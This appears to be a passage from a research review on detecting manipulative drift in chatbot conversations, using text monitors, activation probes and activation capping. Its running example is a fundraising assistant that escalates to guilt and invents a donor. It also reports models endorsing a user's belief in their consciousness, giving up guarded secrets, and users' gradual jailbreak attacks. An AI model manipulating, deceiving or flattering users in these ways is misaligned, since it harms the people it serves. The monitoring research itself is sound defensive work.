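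The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with an assistant that tried to steer them at fixed points. People who got no warnings followed 71.7% of its suggestions, while those who got warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. Requiring a written reply to each warning didn't clearly help (people followed 63.0%), and neither did teaching people about the tactics beforehand. Few people in any group reported the manipulation, and 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Warnings can apparently change what people do without making them better at spotting manipulation.

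Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. For some, the DISARM interface named the tactics in each message, highlighted the wording that used them and tracked their pattern across the conversation. The beliefs of people with the interface moved 78% less towards the model's aim than those of people without it. In earlier interviews, 12 people paid the most attention to labels directly under a message and made little use of a detailed side panel.

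Everyone in both experiments talked to a manipulative assistant, so the results don't show how warnings affect people whose assistant is honest. A general suspicion of chatbots could account for part of the benefit. DISARM also disclosed the assistant's hidden aim, which a monitor that reads only the chat would have to infer.

AI Watchdog scores each exchange separately, and DISARM keeps a record for the user to read. Neither study tested an alarm, such as CUSUM, based on rising pressure. SHIELD, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe as a monitor for manipulative companion chatbots, was evaluated only on synthetic single-turn conversations.

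### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose 1 chat in 1,000 drifts, which is close to the share of randomly sampled Claude conversations with severe potential for distorting reality. The monitor detects 90% of the drifting chats and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 chats, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
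|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting chats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other chats | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 (about 8%) are correct. With the medical classifier's false-alarm rate of 45%, only 0.2% would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to 47%, a far larger gain than detecting every drifting chat would bring.

The 1% also has to apply to whole conversations, because a 1% chance at each turn becomes about an 18% chance over 20 independent turns.

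Few studies include enough harmless conversations to measure such low rates. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. That is 3.7% for 80 conversations, the number of harmless runs in the Role-Goal-Evidence test. Mishra and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary chats and report that CRA-Net caught every synthetic attack with no false alarms. But they chose the threshold using those same chats, so the false-alarm rate on new chats may be higher.

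Setting the threshold by its false-alarm rate is still sensible, because a program that raises alarms all the time can look excellent at early detection. *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold this way for a program that predicts whether a booking or customer-service conversation will fail. The program tracks details such as how often the customer's requirements change, and it finds useful signs after only a quarter of the conversation. The researchers used separate data to choose a threshold that limited false alarms, then kept it fixed for the test.

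A second monitor also reduces false alarms. If it had the same accuracy and reviewed the 1,089 flagged chats, it would flag 81 drifting ones and about 10 others, so 89% of the final alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two LLM judges that both tend to flag sad stories would make many of the same mistakes.

### What to do after an alarm

When 11 of 12 alarms are false, the response to an alarm should do little harm to an innocent conversation. Mishra and colleagues suggest starting with a warning and a request for clarification, then adding confirmation steps, then switching to a stricter model or prompt. They would end the conversation only if the risk persists. HRGuard ends the conversation at the first alarm, which suits a clear request for help with financial grooming but would be excessive for one emotional sentence about a well.

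When the model is the persuader, the software could hold back the message and have the model write another. At turn 5, Dana would get the repair costs again instead of an appeal to guilt. If the alarm was wrong, she would miss one moving story and wait a little longer.

A reminder in the model's input is also easy to add, though in tests by Dongre and colleagues, reminders reduced drift without eliminating it. For Dana's assistant, the reminder should restate the limits, which are to be truthful and leave the decision to her, but not the request for money.

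Replacing the history with a neutral summary is a stronger measure because it removes the earlier appeals, which would remain after a switch to another model. In Şenol's tests, a summary kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher than the full history did. However, an exact program wrote those summaries, and a summary written by the drifting model might preserve that model's slant.

The charity could also show Dana a label such as "this message uses guilt", which would leave the decision to her, in keeping with the system prompt. A company that profits from the pressure has little reason to add such a label, which is an argument for having someone else run the monitor.

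### Cost and privacy

Computing the three CRA signals on an ordinary processor took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn chat. The time rose to 1.7 seconds per turn at 128 turns because the software recalculated the signals from the whole transcript. The Role-Goal-Evidence monitor makes about one language model call per step, and HRGuard with both gates makes up to ten in a five-turn chat.

Mishra and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o-mini judge an eight-turn transcript once costs $0.0003, or $300 for a million conversations, yet they argue that this method is too expensive at scale. Rereading the transcript after every turn would cost roughly four and a half times as much, which is still little for many companies. The delay of one to three seconds may be the bigger obstacle if the check has to finish before each reply.

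Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, which are harder to solve with money. A monitor reads everything the user writes, and in a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. An outside monitor is more independent of the chatbot's owner, but it gives another organisation access to the text. Running the monitor on the user's own device would avoid this. For that reason, AI Watchdog uses a model that anyone can download, but with 70 billion parameters it is too large for most personal computers, and in the study it ran on the researchers' server.

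A monitor meant to protect people can create a file that is more revealing than the conversation itself. CRA's information signal, for example, builds a list of the personal facts that have come up, ranked by sensitivity, whereas CUSUM needs to store only one number per chat. For Dana's chat, the charity could keep the pressure scores, save the text only after an alarm, and delete it once someone has reviewed it.

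## Monitors that read the model's internal activations

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, and they don't appear in the text of Dana's chat. A monitor that reads them might raise an alarm before the assistant writes its appeal to guilt. So far, researchers have mostly tried such monitors on models that are under pressure from someone else, and hardly at all on models that apply pressure.

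### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (5,376 numbers in Gemma 3 27B). A *probe* is a small program that turns such a list into a score.

To build such a monitor for Dana's assistant, researchers could feed the model many messages that people have labelled as plain or guilt-inducing and record its activations at one layer. Subtracting the average activation for plain messages from the average for guilt-inducing ones gives a direction. The projection of a new activation on that direction (its dot product with a vector of length 1) measures how far it lies towards the guilt-inducing side. Alternatively, a small classifier can learn from the labels how much weight to give each number in the activation. During a chat, the software records an activation at every turn, either just before the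 reply starts or averaged over the finished reply, and tracks the resulting score across the conversation.

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8).

| Turn | Activation | Projection | Distance from last turn | Path length so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | (7, 9) | 11.4 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | (7, 1) | 5.0 | 8 | 18 |
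| 5 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 5 | 23 |

The conversation's path has a length of 23 but ends only 1 away from its start. Comparing only the first and last turns would miss the excursion, but the path length includes it. Dividing the distance between start and end by the path length measures how direct the path is. Here the result is 1/23, or about 0.04, whereas a straight path would give 1.

Path length doesn't show what the movement means. A chat that went from wells to recipes and back could have the same path length as one in which the assistant threatened Dana and then apologised. Slow escalation might produce a short path, because each step is small. The projection is more informative if someone has found the right direction.

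### Latent Adversarial Detection

In *Latent Adversarial Detection*, Kulkarni (2026) used path length and related features to detect users who gradually steer a chat towards something the model should refuse. At each user message, the software feeds the conversation so far to the model and records the activation v at the last token. It then calculates five features. The last column gives their values at turn 5 of the example above.

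| Feature | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drift magnitude | ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖ | 5 |
| Cosine similarity | cos(vₜ, vₜ₋₁) | 0.95 |
| Cumulative drift | the sum of all drift magnitudes so far | 23 |
| Drift acceleration | this drift magnitude minus the last one | −3 |
| Mean drift | cumulative drift divided by t − 1 | 5.75 |

A classifier receives the activation and the five features, and flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5. On 797 synthetic conversations held out from training, adding the features raised detection with Gemma 3 27B from 76.2% to 93.8%. The classifier also flagged 7 of the 200 harmless conversations (3.5%).

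Kulkarni repeated the test on four model families (Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Llama), training a new probe for each. Detection rates ranged from 89% to 96%, and the probes raised false alarms on 0.5% to 2.0% of harmless chats. Gemma had the lowest detection rate in this comparison, 89.2%, so the headline figure of 93.8% may be a little high.

The probe often raised its alarm too late, flagging only 22% to 26% of attacks before the first openly harmful message. In a second set, where users steered the chat for nearly seven turns instead of about two, it flagged 66% to 83% in time. A longer lead-up also gives the probe more chances to go off, so the improvement would be stronger evidence that the probe works better on slower attacks if Kulkarni had also measured false alarms on harmless chats of the same length.

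The probe needed training labels for individual turns, so people or models had to mark each one as harmless, steering or openly harmful. When Kulkarni gave every turn the label of its whole conversation, false alarms rose to between 50% and 59%, presumably because the probe learned to treat harmless openings as attacks. A probe for Dana's assistant would similarly need a pressure score for each message, not just a list of chats that ended badly.

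### Path length and the number of turns

Path length can only grow, so it partly measures how long a chat has lasted. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) represented each message by a text embedding (a vector produced by a separate program, without access to the chat model) and used the shape of the path to predict whether an attack had succeeded. The AUROC was 0.991, close to perfect, but successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. Comparing conversations over the same six turns reduced the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.70.

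Kulkarni noticed the problem and removed the turn number from the probe's features, but the probe can still recover it because cumulative drift divided by mean drift is always t − 1. In the example, 23/5.75 = 4, which gives turn 5. Length can't explain all the results, since the probe did worse on long real conversations than on short ones. A comparison at equal length would show how much of the detection rate depends on length.

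### New models and real conversations

Kulkarni's probes did not transfer between models. A probe using only the five features had an F1 score of 63% to 73% on the model it was trained on and about 50% on the others. Any company that updates its model therefore has to collect new activations and train a new probe.

They also failed on unfamiliar data. A probe trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of harmless chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training on a mixture of three sources cut the false alarm rate to between 2% and 4% on a mixed test set, where the probes caught 85% to 89% of attacks. If 1 chat in 1,000 drifts, as assumed for the transcript monitors, fewer than 5% of alarms would be correct.

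The mixed average also combines very different detection rates. The probes caught almost every attack from one source, but that source contained no harmless chats, so they may have recognised the source rather than the attacks. On the real conversations, they caught 52% to 58% of attacks. But an automatic moderation filter labelled each turn in those conversations, and it flags offensive messages whether or not the user is attempting an attack.

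### A direction for the default assistant

Path length doesn't measure direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for one direction that shows how far a model has moved from its usual character. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They then averaged the activations over each role's answers. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers normally minus its average across the roles.

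The method extends *persona vectors*, an earlier technique that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic helped develop. According to Lu and colleagues, that technique takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and finds a direction in the model's activations that researchers can use to monitor or change the trait.

By adding a vector to the models' activations, the researchers showed that the axis affects behaviour. Models pushed away from the assistant end more often claimed to be someone else, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Pushing them towards the assistant end made them less likely to comply when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

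### Which conversations moved the models

The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. Coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them much further away, regardless of which of three models played the user. The models tended to be furthest from the assistant end after messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or asked for a particular author's voice.

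It is less clear that the movement accumulates over a conversation. An embedding of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the change since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. But users' messages become more intense during a conversation, so accumulating drift could produce the same correlation. Sending the same message after different conversation histories would separate the effect of the latest message from that of accumulated drift.

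Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *ContextEcho*, but measured text instead of activations. They copied long, real coding sessions at several points and, in each copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower for assistant-like behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 3, than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. The drop was often present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily.

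This may be compatible with the finding that coding keeps models stable, because the two groups tested different things. Lu and colleagues measured the model while it was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues ran far longer sessions and asked it personal questions after the coding.

Distance from the assistant end also roughly predicts how often a model gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful request. Qwen's position after the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers (between 0.39 and 0.52), accounting for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often when playing a demon.

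### Limiting the movement

*Activation capping* stops a model from moving too far along the axis. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled here to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection h·v is 2, the formula adds 3v and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. The researchers set τ close to the average position of the normal assistant, and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

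Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%. The prompts in the test for harmful responses told the model to adopt a harmful character from the start, so the figure doesn't measure gradual drift. The researchers also chose the best settings using those same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

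The evidence on gradual drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious, and Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. Given the same user messages with capping on, Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, capping stopped Llama from endorsing a user's wish to leave the world behind.

Capping might do little for Dana, because a fundraising assistant that uses guilt may score in the normal range on this axis. In Llama, "strategic" and "patient" were among the traits closest to the default assistant, and a manipulative assistant can have both. A direction for guilt or deception would be a better candidate, but it would need its own tests.

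### What activations add to text

In Kulkarni's test, reading activations had a clear advantage over counting words. A classifier trained on the same conversations but using only word frequencies caught 95.1% of attacks and flagged 58.6% of harmless chats. Word counts were a weak baseline because many of the harmless chats covered the same subjects as the attacks. A language model trained on the same labels would have been a stronger one.

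Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, made a closer comparison. One AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to share a secret that its operator had told it to protect. Before each output, a probe estimated whether the second agent was about to give in. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen3-32B on test conversations, comparing only outputs from the same scenario and round.

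| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.98 |
| Word-frequency classifier trained on the same labels | 0.96 |
| Text monitor without training | 0.75 |

Most of the probe's advantage over the untrained monitor therefore came from the labels. The probe also gave very little advance warning. In the development data, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.75 when it had to predict one step earlier, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when it had to predict whether the agent would ever give in.

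False alarms are a problem for any monitor that stops the conversation. At a threshold that caught 82% of the outputs in which the agent gave in, the probe flagged 5.5% of outputs in conversations where the agent never gave in. Because these conversations were long, 59% of them had at least one flag. The probe also flagged cases where the agent had permission to share the secret. A probe for emotional appeals could likewise stop the assistant from telling a true and relevant story about the girl.

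Other results are more favourable to activations. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes to find sentences that commit a model to agreeing with the user. It reports that the probes reached 74% to 85% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) and did better than text alone when the commitment was strong. However, it studied sentences within a single reply, not change across turns. Model size may also matter. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) examined eight models and found a usable direction for giving in to a user's objections only above a certain size.

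### Probes on persuasive conversations

The work closest to Dana's case is *How Do LLMs Persuade?* by Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025). They ran finished conversations through a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and trained probes on its activations. After each turn, the probes estimated whether the persuader was succeeding, the target's personality, and whether the persuader was relying on logic, emotion or credibility. In one test set, people asked other people to donate to charity.

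The probe for success was most accurate around the middle of those conversations, when people usually said whether they would give. In dialogues between models, it was most accurate in the last turn or two. In one failed attempt, the probe's estimate of the chance of success fell sharply when the target refused, then rose when the target wished the persuader a nice day. The probe might also misclassify a friendly goodbye from Dana as a success.

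The probe for tactics would miss much of the escalation in her chat because it estimates which kind of appeal is present, not how strong it is. The girl's story at turn 3 and the guilt at turn 5 are both emotional appeals. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on which tactic a message used.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a probe on a persuader whose tactics escalate. In Kulkarni's and Raghav's tests, the pressure came from the other party. Likewise, in the multi-turn conversations in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception probes, a simulated user pressed a model for up to four turns to abandon a correct answer.

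A direct test would give an open model the charity's instructions, let it write its own messages to many simulated visitors, and have people score each message for pressure. The probe would have to predict each message's score before the assistant wrote it, for charitable causes that weren't in the probe's training data. It should also beat a text classifier trained on the same scores. If it doesn't, it could be detecting only that the visitor has just refused.

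Activations could help most at turn 6, where the assistant invents a donor, because they might differ when it makes something up. Detecting this difference would require probing the assistant itself rather than a second model that reads the transcript.

### Who can use a probe

The main obstacle is access to the model's activations. If the charity runs an open model on its own servers, recording activations adds about 100 milliseconds per turn by Kulkarni's estimate, and retraining the probe takes less than 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Collecting labelled conversations for each new model would take far longer.

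If the charity uses a closed commercial model, normally only the developer can probe or cap its activations. The charity could still pass the transcript to an open model and probe that model, as Jaipersaud and colleagues did, or train a text classifier. It could also try to correct the drift by adding text to the conversation. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected kind of answer, which restored assistant-like behaviour in nearly all the models they measured. Control exchanges suggested that much of the benefit came from the interruption, regardless of its content.
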